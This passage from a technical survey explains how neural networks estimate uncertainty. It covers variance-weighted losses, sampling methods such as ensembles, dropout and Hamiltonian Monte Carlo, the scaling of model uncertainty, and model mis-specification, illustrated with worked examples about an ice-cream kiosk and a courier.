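The network first fits the best straight line and raises its variance to match the large residuals. Errors above and below the line cancel, so there is little to push it away from this solution. Eventually it begins to fit one end of the curve. The variance shrinks there, the weight of those points rises, and the remaining points lose influence. In the end, a point in the neglected region counted about a hundredth as much as it would have under equal weighting. The predicted variance in that region is large, although the true noise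 is tiny, because the network's own error has gone into the noise estimate. (Mis-specification has the same effect, for a different reason.)

Giving less weight to points with high variance makes sense if the variance is real noise. But the loss depends only on the size of the residuals, which are also large in regions that are hard to learn. When Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to predict the movement of a simulated object, the neglected cases were the most important ones, where something non-trivial happened to the object. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) attributes a similar "optimization laziness" to the same division by the variance, in data where some outcomes are rare.

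The estimated variance can also be too small. If a large network fits every training point exactly, noise included, the residuals are zero and the second slope becomes $1/(2\sigma^2)$. This is always positive, so each update lowers the variance, and the slope gets steeper as the variance shrinks. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) calls this variance overfitting and recommends fitting the variance on data not used to fit the mean. Nix and Weigend argued for this in 1994.

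### The beta-weighted loss

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy for the neglect of hard regions is to multiply each case's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier counts as a constant when the gradients are computed, so the network cannot lower its loss by changing it. The slopes become

$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}}$$

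The second is still zero on average when the variance equals the average squared residual, so the target for the variance is unchanged. The difference is in how strongly each case affects the mean, as the two cases above show.

| $\beta$ | Pull of the well-fitted case | Pull of the badly fitted case | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | ordinary likelihood |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | error divided by the standard deviation |
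| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | same as squared error |

With $\beta = 0.5$ the network fitted the sine curve without trouble. On the simulated object, the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point, but it did not improve every result. On a small yacht dataset the error nearly doubled, and in a test on indoor distances the mean improved slightly but the likelihood got worse. Training on squared error alone, which gives no variance, was the most accurate or statistically tied for most accurate on all 12 of their standard datasets. Methods that account for uncertainty about the variance itself generally had better likelihoods but needed more computation.

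Those tests measure the quality of the forecasts, and a forecast can be good even if its estimate of the noise is poor. Chen and Yu simulated their noise, so they could check the estimates directly. With $X$ as the only input and the ordinary likelihood, their five networks estimated the average noise variance as 5.44, when the true value was 3.09, and the typical error of the estimate across inputs was 3.70. The typical error was 0.60 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.72 with $\beta = 1$, although $\beta = 1$ was the best setting for both of the other methods they tried.

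The beta-weighted loss is still a standard baseline. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which atmospheric measurements to collect, compares its method with this loss and with a stricter one called Faithful. In Faithful, the variance term does not affect the mean or the features the network computes from its inputs, so a poor variance estimate cannot make the mean less accurate.

### Networks with a random input

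A variance output still assumes a bell curve. For the courier without weather data, the best bell curve centres on 33 minutes, a time that hardly any delivery takes, since the actual times cluster around 30 and 36. A network of the kind described earlier, with a random number $z$ as an extra input, can represent this pattern:

$$y = f(x, z; w) + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with constant variance. The network could use $z$ in place of the unmeasured weather by learning to add 6 minutes whenever $z$ is positive, which happens half the time.

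Training has to infer the weights and a value of $z$ for every record. A new case has no outcome from which to infer $z$, so the forecast averages over fresh draws from the original bell curve. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues tested this in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), using data that followed $10 \sin x$ or $10 \cos x$ with equal probability. The network reproduced both branches, and its noise estimate was lowest near the point where they cross, as it should be. The result depended on how they approximated the posterior. One setting agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the reference, but two others, including standard variational inference, did not.

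*Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) shows a drawback of the extra flexibility, which is that the same data can have two explanations, one that relies on the weights and another that relies on the inferred values of $z$. In the paper's simplest case, the network is a single unit whose output, when positive, is $w(x + z)$. For any non-zero number $C$, replacing $w$ by $w/C$ and $z$ by $(C-1)x + Cz$ leaves the output unchanged.

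Suppose the true weight is 2, and a record has $x = 1.5$ and $z = 1$, so the output is 5. With $C = 0.5$, the alternative weight is 4 and the alternative $z$ is −0.25, which also gives 5. The two networks fit the training data equally well, but on a new case with $x = 1.5$ and $z = 0$, the true network predicts 3 and the alternative predicts 6. The alternative also doubles the effect of every new draw of $z$, so it overstates the noise.

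Yacoby and colleagues prove that, in this model, the single most probable combination of weights and $z$ values gives the wrong explanation once there is enough data. If the true values of $z$ have a variance of 1 and every record has $x = 1.5$, the mean square of the alternative values is 0.81. The alternative values are closer to zero, so they are more probable under the bell curve. Every new record brings another $z$ and adds to this advantage, until it outweighs any reasonable prior on the weight.

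The proof concerns the most probable combination, and Yacoby and colleagues say that nobody knows whether averaging over the whole posterior has the same fault. But the approximations that are practical to compute often get stuck in such solutions. The sign of this is that the inferred $z$ depends on $x$, although the model assumes the two are independent.

Their remedy starts from the weights of an ordinary network, with every $z$ at zero, and then penalises any dependence of $z$ on $x$ and any departure of $z$'s distribution from the bell curve. On all 11 datasets, this gave a better likelihood on test data than standard training of the same model, though some gains were slight. They describe the method as an extension of their analysis, not as ready for safety-critical use.

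### Noise in classification

A classifier does not need a second output to describe noise, because the class probabilities from each setting of the weights already do so. Xiao and Wang give the example of a restaurant review consisting only of the word "good", which might accompany three, four or five stars. If the three ratings are equally common among such reviews, the entropy of the rating is 1.58 bits. Collecting more one-word reviews will not reduce this entropy, but a longer review might.

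Kendall and Gal nevertheless added a variance to classifiers, to get the same protection against wrong labels as in regression. Their network predicts a mean and a variance for each class's score, before the scores become probabilities. It draws random scores from the bell curves with these means and variances, converts each draw to probabilities and averages the results. Xiao and Wang use the average variance of the scores as their measure of noise in classification, though they concede that it does not directly measure noise in the outcome. The entropy of the averaged probabilities measures that noise directly if the probabilities are right.

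### Noise that a question would remove

In both the one-word review and the courier's weather, the missing information exists and someone could supply it. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) proposed separating this kind of noise from the rest in systems that can ask their users questions. Its example is the prompt "Who won the race?", where the user has a particular race in mind.

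Let $z$ now be the user's full intention, $p_z$ the distribution of answers once it is known, and $p$ the distribution given only the prompt. If knowing $z$ makes the wording of the prompt irrelevant, then

$$H(p) = \mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, p)]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term is the specification uncertainty, which a clarified prompt would remove. The term before it is the residual noise. This is Chen and Yu's result under the logarithmic rule, with the intention as the extra input. Model uncertainty comes on top as a third term. In the courier's case, using variance, the specification part would be 9 and the residual part 1.

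Hou and colleagues (2024) and Walha and colleagues (2026) had earlier also compared a model's answers across clarified prompts, but they labelled the uncertainty that remained after clarification as epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that some uncertainty would remain even for a perfect model if the answer is random once the question is clear. Calling it epistemic would lead people to try to improve a model that cannot get better.

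Prompts and answers alone cannot separate the two kinds of noise. Suppose a question about a race has two equally probable names as its answer. If the user could mean either of two past races with different winners, asking which race removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If the user means a single future race between two evenly matched runners, asking for clarification removes none of it. Vashurin and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write five possible clarifications of each text input. They treated these as samples of what the user might mean, so the accuracy of their estimate is limited by the quality of the model's guesses.

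One test was whether the specification term could pick out incomplete inputs. The score is the probability that an incomplete input gets a higher value than a complete one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For passages with a key phrase deleted, the specification term scored 0.77 to 0.79 across three groups of models, and the ordinary noise term, computed without any clarifications, scored 0.74 to 0.77. The gap was much wider for questions that were ambiguous as written, where the specification term scored 0.60 to 0.67 and the noise term 0.49 to 0.51.

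Another test, on complete inputs, compared how well each term predicted wrong answers. Residual noise was usually the best of the three, with scores of 0.71 to 0.81, but the undivided noise term did better in all six comparisons, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84. On this evidence, splitting the noise term helps a system decide whether to ask a question, but does not help it judge whether to trust its answer.

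## Model uncertainty: what more data can remove

More records narrow down the weight in the kiosk's model, but they don't make daily sales less variable. Model uncertainty is the spread over weights that remains after training, within a fixed model class. It affects a forecast only if the plausible weights give different predictions. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their weights, changes the setting of the weights but leaves the output exactly the same. So no matter how many records there are, more than one setting of the weights remains plausible, though the network's predictions can still settle on a single value.

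### How the variance falls

Let the kiosk's weight now take any value, with a bell-curve prior of standard deviation 1, and keep the daily scatter at 10 cones. Each recorded day at temperature $x_i$ adds $x_i^2/10^2$ to the precision of the weight, which is one divided by its variance. After $N$ days,

$$\mathrm{Var}(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i x_i^2/100}$$

and the model uncertainty in a forecast for temperature $x$ is $x^2$ times this. A day at 20 °C adds 4 to the precision, so after $N$ such days the model uncertainty in a forecast for 30 °C is $900/(1+4N)$.

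| Days recorded at 20 °C | Model uncertainty (variance) | Model uncertainty (cones) | Noise variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 180 | 13.4 | 100 | 280 |
| 10 | 22 | 4.7 | 100 | 122 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 100 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |

After the first few days, the prior has little effect. From then on, ten times as many records reduce the variance by a factor of about ten and the standard deviation by a factor of about three.

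Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, give the formula for any number of weights. If the prediction is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x)$, the weights have prior covariance $S_0$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, then the model uncertainty at $x$ is

$$\phi(x)^\top\big(S_0^{-1} + \sigma^{-2}\,\Phi^\top\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

where $\Phi$ has one row of features for each training record. An extra record never increases this quantity. If new records keep coming from the same distribution, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the model uncertainty shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

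Classification has the same rate. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that with many records the mutual information is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{v_k}{p_k}$$

in nats, where $p_k$ is the true probability of category $k$ and $v_k$ is the posterior variance of its predicted probability. The variance $v_k$ falls as $1/N$, so the sum does too.

The records also have to come from conditions in which the uncertain weights affect the output. Suppose the kiosk model has a second weight, $u$, which multiplies the number of degrees above 30 and has a prior standard deviation of 5. (Hidden units in neural networks often work like this, with an output of zero until the input passes a threshold.) For a day at 36 °C, $u$ contributes a variance of $6^2 \times 25 = 900$. A thousand days at 20 °C reduce the first weight's contribution to 0.3 but leave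 $u$'s contribution at 900, because $u$ has no effect on sales at 20 °C. A single day at 36 °C then cuts the total from 900 to 90, and ten such days cut it to about 10.

### When it vanishes

Model uncertainty at a given input vanishes only if independent records informative about that input keep arriving, the prior does not exclude the weights that fit best, and weights that fit the data equally well agree about the prediction. Jain and Bates's theorem also assumes that the model class contains the truth and that only one setting of the weights matches it. They concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

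Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012 that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a wrong model concentrates on the best-in-class model (the member of the class closest to the truth), with a variance that also falls as $1/N$.

Rosso and colleagues measured model uncertainty in image classifiers trained on increasingly large subsets of the same data. It usually fell as a power of the number of records, but the exponent varied unpredictably with the architecture, the optimiser and the method of estimation. Model uncertainty rose with more data in one case, which combined dropout with an optimiser that avoids sharp minima. When they fine-tuned a language model on growing datasets, its model uncertainty stayed flat, which they attribute to the far larger amount of data used in pre-training. They conclude that even large datasets seldom make model uncertainty negligible.

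### Five ways to obtain sampled networks

Without the kiosk's exact formula, practitioners have to work with sampled networks, and the methods differ in how they find them.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to sampling from the exact posterior. It treats a setting of the weights as a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior probability, so probable settings lie in valleys. Each round gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint with a probability that corrects for the error introduced by the steps. A long enough run visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability.

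The method takes a lot of computation because each small step needs the gradient of the log posterior, which requires a pass through all the training data. Rosso and colleagues used it on a toy problem, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and kept 200 samples after 1,000 warm-up rounds. A run can also be too short to explore all the probable settings of the weights. If improbable settings separate two probable regions, the sampler may stay in one, and nobody could tell from the samples that the other exists.

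Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts it to be as close to the posterior as possible. In the version called Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues published in 2015, every weight has its own bell curve with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. Each training step draws weights $w_i = m_i + s_i\varepsilon_i$, with $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard bell curve, and changes the means and standard deviations so as to reduce

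$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)]$$

The left-hand term penalises departure from the prior, and the right-hand term rewards fit to the data. Training with this objective takes little more computation than ordinary training, although it has twice as many parameters to learn and the random draws make progress noisier.

Independent bell curves cannot represent correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, because the data determine their sum much better than their difference. The true variance is 0.2 for the sum and 3.8 for the difference. The closest independent bell curves each have a variance of 0.19, which gives 0.38 for both the sum and the difference. A forecast that depends on the difference would have a tenth of the variance it should.

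The Laplace approximation begins with ordinary training, which finds a peak of the posterior. It then measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves at that peak and fits a bell curve with the same curvature:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\big(\hat w,\; \Sigma\big), \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = -\nabla^2 \log p(w \mid D)\,\big|_{w = \hat w}$$

The approximation is exact for the kiosk, because the curvature after $N$ days at 20 °C is $1 + 4N$. For a network with a million weights, the matrix of curvatures has $10^{12}$ entries, so practitioners simplify it or apply the method to only some of the weights. The approximation ignores every other peak. In directions with little curvature, the bell curve can also be so wide that it includes weights that fit the data badly.

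Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of hidden units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Practitioners normally stop doing this after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that they continue, and showed that the result can be interpreted as a form of variational inference. The procedure for a new input is to run the network $T$ times, with a fresh random selection of units off each time, and record the predicted mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ from each run. With $\bar\mu$ the average of the means,

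$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\mu_t - \bar\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2$$

which is the usual split into model uncertainty and inherent noise.

The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) warns that the sampled networks may differ too little, because they all derive from one parent, and that the results are sensitive to the dropout rate. In the kiosk example, if the model has a single unit and dropout switches it off one time in ten, the forecast for 30 °C is 150 cones in nine runs out of ten and zero in the other. The standard deviation is then 45 cones whether the owner has ten records or ten thousand. The effect is less extreme in large networks, because other units can compensate for a missing one. Rosso and colleagues found that the spread from dropout usually falls as data accumulate, but the method does not guarantee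 that it falls at the right rate.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five or ten, that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it in 2017. The computation needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of networks, but the networks can reach quite different solutions, whereas the Laplace approximation describes only one.

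However, an ensemble does not sample from a posterior, so its spread can differ from the posterior's. The kiosk's original one-weight model has only one best weight, so ten training runs from different starts would all converge to it and have zero spread, even though the posterior standard deviation of that weight is still 0.16 after ten days at 20 °C.

Training a single network part of the way and then continuing copies of it separately takes less compute than training every member of an ensemble from scratch. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested this on small language models they trained themselves. According to the curve they fitted, copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63 per cent of the disagreement that independent networks would have. When the copies trained only small add-ons to a frozen network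 (LoRA adapters, a common way to customise language models), disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four. The researchers suspect that methods which build a posterior around a single solution have the same weakness, but they did not test those methods.

### The dataset and the random start

A trained network depends on which records happened to be in its training data and on the random choices made during training. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, call the resulting variation data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty. (Other authors use "data uncertainty" for inherent noise.) The law of total variance separates them. If $\mu(D, s)$ is the prediction after training on dataset $D$ with random choices $s$, then

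$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\mu]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(\mu)\big]$$

The first term on the right is data uncertainty, and the second is procedural uncertainty.

A Bayesian posterior is computed from the one dataset the modeller has, but in simple cases its spread is almost the same as the spread of best-fitting weights across repeated datasets. If many kiosks with the same true weight each recorded ten days at 20 °C, their best-fitting weights would have a standard deviation of 0.158, and the posterior standard deviation at any one of them is 0.156. Jain and Bates prove a similar agreement for classifiers when data are plentiful, under the assumptions listed above. With few records or a strong prior, the two spreads can differ without either being wrong.

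Jiménez and colleagues measured both parts in an artificial problem. The true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. They drew 20 separate datasets from this problem and trained 10 networks on each, with different starting weights. They used the variance of the 200 predictions at each input as the reference. They then trained an ordinary ensemble of 10 networks on one dataset.

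With 100 records per dataset, the reference variance averaged 0.041 and the ensemble's estimate averaged 0.007. The estimate was much closer once Jiménez and colleagues removed data uncertainty from the reference, as expected, because the ensemble's members all share a dataset and cannot reflect variation between datasets. But this may not explain the whole shortfall, because they also report that procedural uncertainty made up most of the reference variance at almost every input. An ensemble that captured it fully should have given an estimate more than half as large as the reference.

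The match was closer in a test on real data, where networks predicted the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. They obtained a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the data. An ensemble trained on one per cent of the trips gave a variance of 0.0083. The researchers also ran other methods on both problems, including a bootstrap ensemble, in which each network trains on its own random resample of the data.

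| Average model uncertainty (variance) | Artificial curve, 100 records | Artificial curve, 500 records | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
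| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

In the averages that Jiménez and colleagues report for the artificial curve, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation were far above the reference at both sample sizes, and variational inference was above it with 100 records. These results are inconsistent with their statement that every method fell below the reference. The most surprising result is that the bootstrap ensemble did no better than the ordinary ensemble, even though resampling is supposed to imitate drawing new datasets.

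The high figures for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are probably weak evidence about the true posterior. The run on the artificial curve used only 200 samples, and with 100 records its average estimate of the noise was 9.08, compared with 0.83 for the reference networks. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the curve. Variational inference had similar trouble with the taxi trips, where it estimated the noise variance at 1.89, compared with 0.12 for the deep ensemble. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about exact Bayesian inference, though it is good evidence about ensembles.

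The reference also describes the variation of a single network, but an ensemble's forecast is the average of its members. Averaging ten networks divides the procedural variance by ten. For the taxi trips, the variance of that average would be about $0.0033 + 0.0096/10 = 0.0043$, roughly half of what the ensemble estimated. An ensemble can therefore overstate the variance of its own forecast even when it leaves out data uncertainty entirely.

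Jain and Bates measured how much uncertainty an ensemble leaves out in classification. For each of four tasks, they made up to 25 resampled versions of the training data and trained an ensemble of the same size on each. Data uncertainty was 11 per cent as large as procedural uncertainty for a standard set of 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10), 30 per cent for 1.28 million photographs, 37 per cent for 120,000 news articles and 66 per cent for 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble captured 84 to 98 per cent of the procedural uncertainty. The omission therefore seems modest for large datasets but considerable for a small medical one.

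They suggest that training more networks may be a better way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data. This is right for the procedural part of the averaged forecast's uncertainty, which computation alone can reduce. But the measured disagreement between the ensemble's members would not fall, because adding networks does not make them more alike.

### The collapse in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks had less model uncertainty than smaller ones, although one might expect the opposite because more weights offer more ways to fit the same data. They trained ensembles of 10 networks, and single networks with dropout, at many combinations of network size and dataset size. On images of handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the training set grew, as it should, but it also fell as the networks grew.

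Large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images had low mutual information, even though they should have been the most uncertain. In a separate test, the uncertainty of an ensemble of larger image networks rose as the training set grew towards a thousand images, and then fell. For large networks with little data, mutual information was worse than guessing at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

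Some of this decline may be justified. Larger networks were also more accurate on the same data, so there was less to be uncertain about. Whether model uncertainty should grow with network size also depends on the prior. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that if the prior variance of the weights scales inversely with a layer's width, the spread of the network's predictions before training approaches a constant as the layer widens. But neither point explains why a network trained on very few photographs should have little model uncertainty.

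Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced the decline on handwritten digits and proposed an explanation. Suppose a user groups networks into ensembles and measures the disagreement between the groups' averages. If single networks have variance $V$, averages of $M$ networks have variance $V/M$, which approaches zero as the groups grow. Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 image classifiers into larger and larger groups. A wide network also adds up the outputs of many units, so it may itself act as an ensemble, and an ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. The theory of infinitely wide networks is consistent with this explanation, because under suitable conditions training leads to the same function from any random start.

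To test the idea, Kirsch searched a single wide network for 10 smaller networks by learning which weights to keep for each. The 10 disagreed with each other nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble of the same width. Kirsch says that this is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The search rewarded differences between the smaller networks, so it may have created some of the disagreement that Kirsch measured.

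*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), a follow-up to the original finding, attributes that finding to poor approximations to the posterior, not to mutual information as a measure. It also proposes adding a term called the conflictual loss to the training loss of ensembles. In its experiments, this term restored the expected behaviour without reducing accuracy.

Rosso and colleagues' results fit that diagnosis. In image classifiers with 12 to 60 million weights, model uncertainty rose with network size when it was estimated with a recent form of variational inference, but not when it was estimated with Monte Carlo dropout on the same family of networks. With dropout in vision transformers, a different type of network, model uncertainty fell slowly as size increased. Whether the collapse occurs in large networks therefore depends on the estimation method and the architecture.

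In language models, disagreement between networks declines gradually as they grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared networks of similar size across several public model families and their own small models. In their fits, disagreement falls by 17 to 37 per cent for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. The error that remains after averaging the networks falls faster, by 32 to 53 per cent, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is.

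More training data reduced the disagreement between networks less than expected from the $1/N$ rule. In the small models, adding more text hardly changed the disagreement once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per weight.

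## Model mis-specification and what it does to the other two estimates

If the kiosk's model cannot represent the true relationship between temperature and sales, every plausible setting of the weights gives a wrong forecast. The resulting error usually raises the estimate of inherent noise, but it does not stop model uncertainty from falling.

### Two meanings of the word

In statistics, a model is mis-specified if the true distribution of outcomes lies outside the model class. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, add that every model is mis-specified to some degree, because it simplifies reality. Zhu and Laptev use the word for a different problem, more commonly called distribution shift, in which the test samples come from a different population than the training samples.

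Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose outcomes follow the curve $x^2$, and someone fits a straight line to them and applies it to new inputs from the same range. No straight line can match the curve, even though the population is the same.

Now suppose that the kiosk's model is correct, with a true weight of 5, and the owner has recorded sales on 100 days at 20 °C. A rival then opens across the road, and sales drop to 3 cones per degree. The model class still contains the true relationship, which is a fixed weight times the temperature. But the posterior is based on the old records, so the forecast for a 30 °C day is 150 cones, with a model uncertainty of 1.5 cones. The kiosk sells about 90.

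The remedies also differ. More points from the same range will never make the straight line curve, so that model has to be changed. The kiosk owner can keep the model but has to discard the old records and collect new ones.

### How researchers classify it

Kato and colleagues found three practices in the literature. Some researchers assume that the model class is large enough to contain the truth, so there is no mis-specification to classify. Others leave mis-specification out even though it is present, which Kato and colleagues consider the most common case. A third group counts it as part of epistemic uncertainty.

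Hüllermeier and Waegeman belong to the third group. They distinguish the ideal prediction at an input, the prediction of the best model in the class, and the prediction of the model that training produces. They call the gap between the first two "model uncertainty" and the gap between the last two "approximation uncertainty". Both gaps count as epistemic because better knowledge could in principle close them.

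Malinin and Gales, in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), added a separate category called distributional uncertainty. Kato and colleagues treat this as another name for mis-specification, but Jiménez and colleagues are right to describe it as a shift between training and test data. The category therefore matches what Zhu and Laptev mean by "misspecification", not what statisticians mean by it.

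*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) lists model bias and distribution shift separately and gives a remedy for each source of epistemic uncertainty. Better optimisation or an ensemble reduces the variation between training runs, and more data reduces the variation between datasets. Reducing model bias requires a larger model class or better assumptions. Dealing with distribution shift usually requires new data, recalibration or knowledge of the new conditions.

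| Authors | Doubt about the weights | Truth outside the model class | Test data from another population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Laptev | model uncertainty | no term | model misspecification |
| Hüllermeier and Waegeman | approximation uncertainty | model uncertainty | no term |
| Malinin and Gales | model uncertainty | no term | distributional uncertainty |
| Jiménez and colleagues | estimation uncertainty | approximation error | distributional uncertainty |
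| Haußmann and colleagues | data and training variability | model bias | domain shift |

Classing mis-specification as "epistemic" can mislead users in practice. Many authors explain that word as "reducible with more data", and a user who accepts this explanation will respond to a wrong model by collecting more data, which cannot help. Physicists already have a suitable term, systematic uncertainty, for an error that persists with infinite data, and Haußmann and colleagues apply it to both model bias and domain shift.

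### Whether flexible networks escape

A large network can approximate almost any continuous curve. Jiménez and colleagues largely accept that mis-specification in the form of approximation error, the gap between the truth and the best model in the class, is therefore a problem only for simple models. Kato and colleagues are less sure. The approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and a network large enough to contain the truth may also overfit its training data.

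Even if the model class contains the truth, the prior can pull the forecast away from it. This error is called estimation bias, and unlike approximation error, it disappears as data accumulate. Suppose the kiosk's true weight is 7 and the owner's prior is a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. After one day at 20 °C, the posterior mean will be 6.6 on average, which makes the forecast for 30 °C 12 cones too low. The bias falls to 1.5 cones after ten days and 0.15 after a hundred.

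The bias may disappear very slowly. According to *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* (2019), Bayesian intervals become unreliable if the squared bias of the estimate exceeds its variance. For the kiosk, the two are equal after one day, and after that the squared bias is smaller. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, they are not equal until day 10,000. After one day, this narrow prior gives a model uncertainty of only 2.9 cones, compared with 13.4 for the wider prior, but the bias is 58 cones instead of 12.

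Much like a narrow prior, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), early stopping and dropout limit how strongly a network responds to its training data, which reduces the variance of its predictions and increases their bias. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that variance alone is a poor guide to how much a regularised network has learned.

Making the mean more flexible cannot correct a wrong assumption about the noise. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) contrasts regression with classification. A classifier's output can represent any set of class probabilities, so a large enough classifier can come close to the true ones, whatever they are. A regression network that outputs a Gaussian distribution can represent only Gaussian noise, however many weights it has.

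Their example is a car approaching a point where its lane splits in two. Human drivers steer left or right, and the average of their steering angles points between the lanes. A network that predicts a single bell curve centres it on that average, so a car that follows the central prediction crashes.

In a simplified version, the outcome was $x^3 + 50$ or $x^3 - 50$ with equal probability, plus noise with a variance of 9. The best-fitting bell curve has the correct mean, $x^3$, and the correct variance, $50^2 + 9 = 2{,}509$, but, as in the courier example, it centres on a value that practically never occurs. Cervera and colleagues also trained a Bayesian network with constant noise on this problem. Its model uncertainty vanished within the training range because the data determined the mean. The bias of the mean prediction is zero here too, so even measuring it perfectly would not reveal this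 kind of mis-specification.

Bayesian averaging does not solve the problem. Suppose the noise variance is fixed at 9. The predictive distribution would match the truth exactly if half the posterior were on networks that follow the upper branch and half on networks that follow the lower. But Bayes' rule scores each network on all the records. A network that follows the upper branch is about 100 away from half of them, so its mean squared error is about 5,000. A network that runs between the branches is about 50 away from every record, so its mean squared error is about 2,500. The posterior therefore concentrates on networks that run between the branches.

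The noise assumption can also fail less visibly. Kato and colleagues consider outcomes with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the kiosk's sales have a standard deviation of 5 cones on most days, but 40 cones on one day in twenty. The overall standard deviation is then about 10 cones. If sales followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, they would miss the mean by more than four standard deviations about once in 16,000 days, but the true rate is about once in 65 days. With unlimited data, a network that assumes a bell curve would learn the right mean and variance but still underestimate the probability of a very bad day.

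Cervera and colleagues recommend a normalizing flow, which uses a learned, invertible function to turn a bell curve into a more flexible distribution. They tested it on steering angles recorded from human driving. The negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was −2.00 with constant noise, −2.76 when the network also predicted the variance, and −2.91 with a flow. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the variance change with the input. Flows take more computation and probably more data.

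### The large-data limit

Suppose the kiosk's weight can only be 4, 5 or 6, as in the first example, but true sales are 5.4 cones per degree. At 20 °C the kiosk sells 108 cones on average, while the three weights predict 80, 100 and 120. None of these weights is correct, but Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them.

Let $K_w$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast for weight $w$ from the true distribution, averaged over the training inputs. After $N$ records, the odds between two weights are roughly

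$$\frac{p(w_1 \mid D)}{p(w_2 \mid D)} \approx \frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)}\, e^{N(K_{w_2} - K_{w_1})}$$

For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Here it is $8^2/200 = 0.32$ for a weight of 5 and $12^2/200 = 0.72$ for a weight of 6. The odds in favour of 5 over 6 are typically about 55 to 1 after ten days and about 500 million to 1 after fifty. By then model uncertainty has almost disappeared, but the forecast for 30 °C is 150 cones and the true average is 162.

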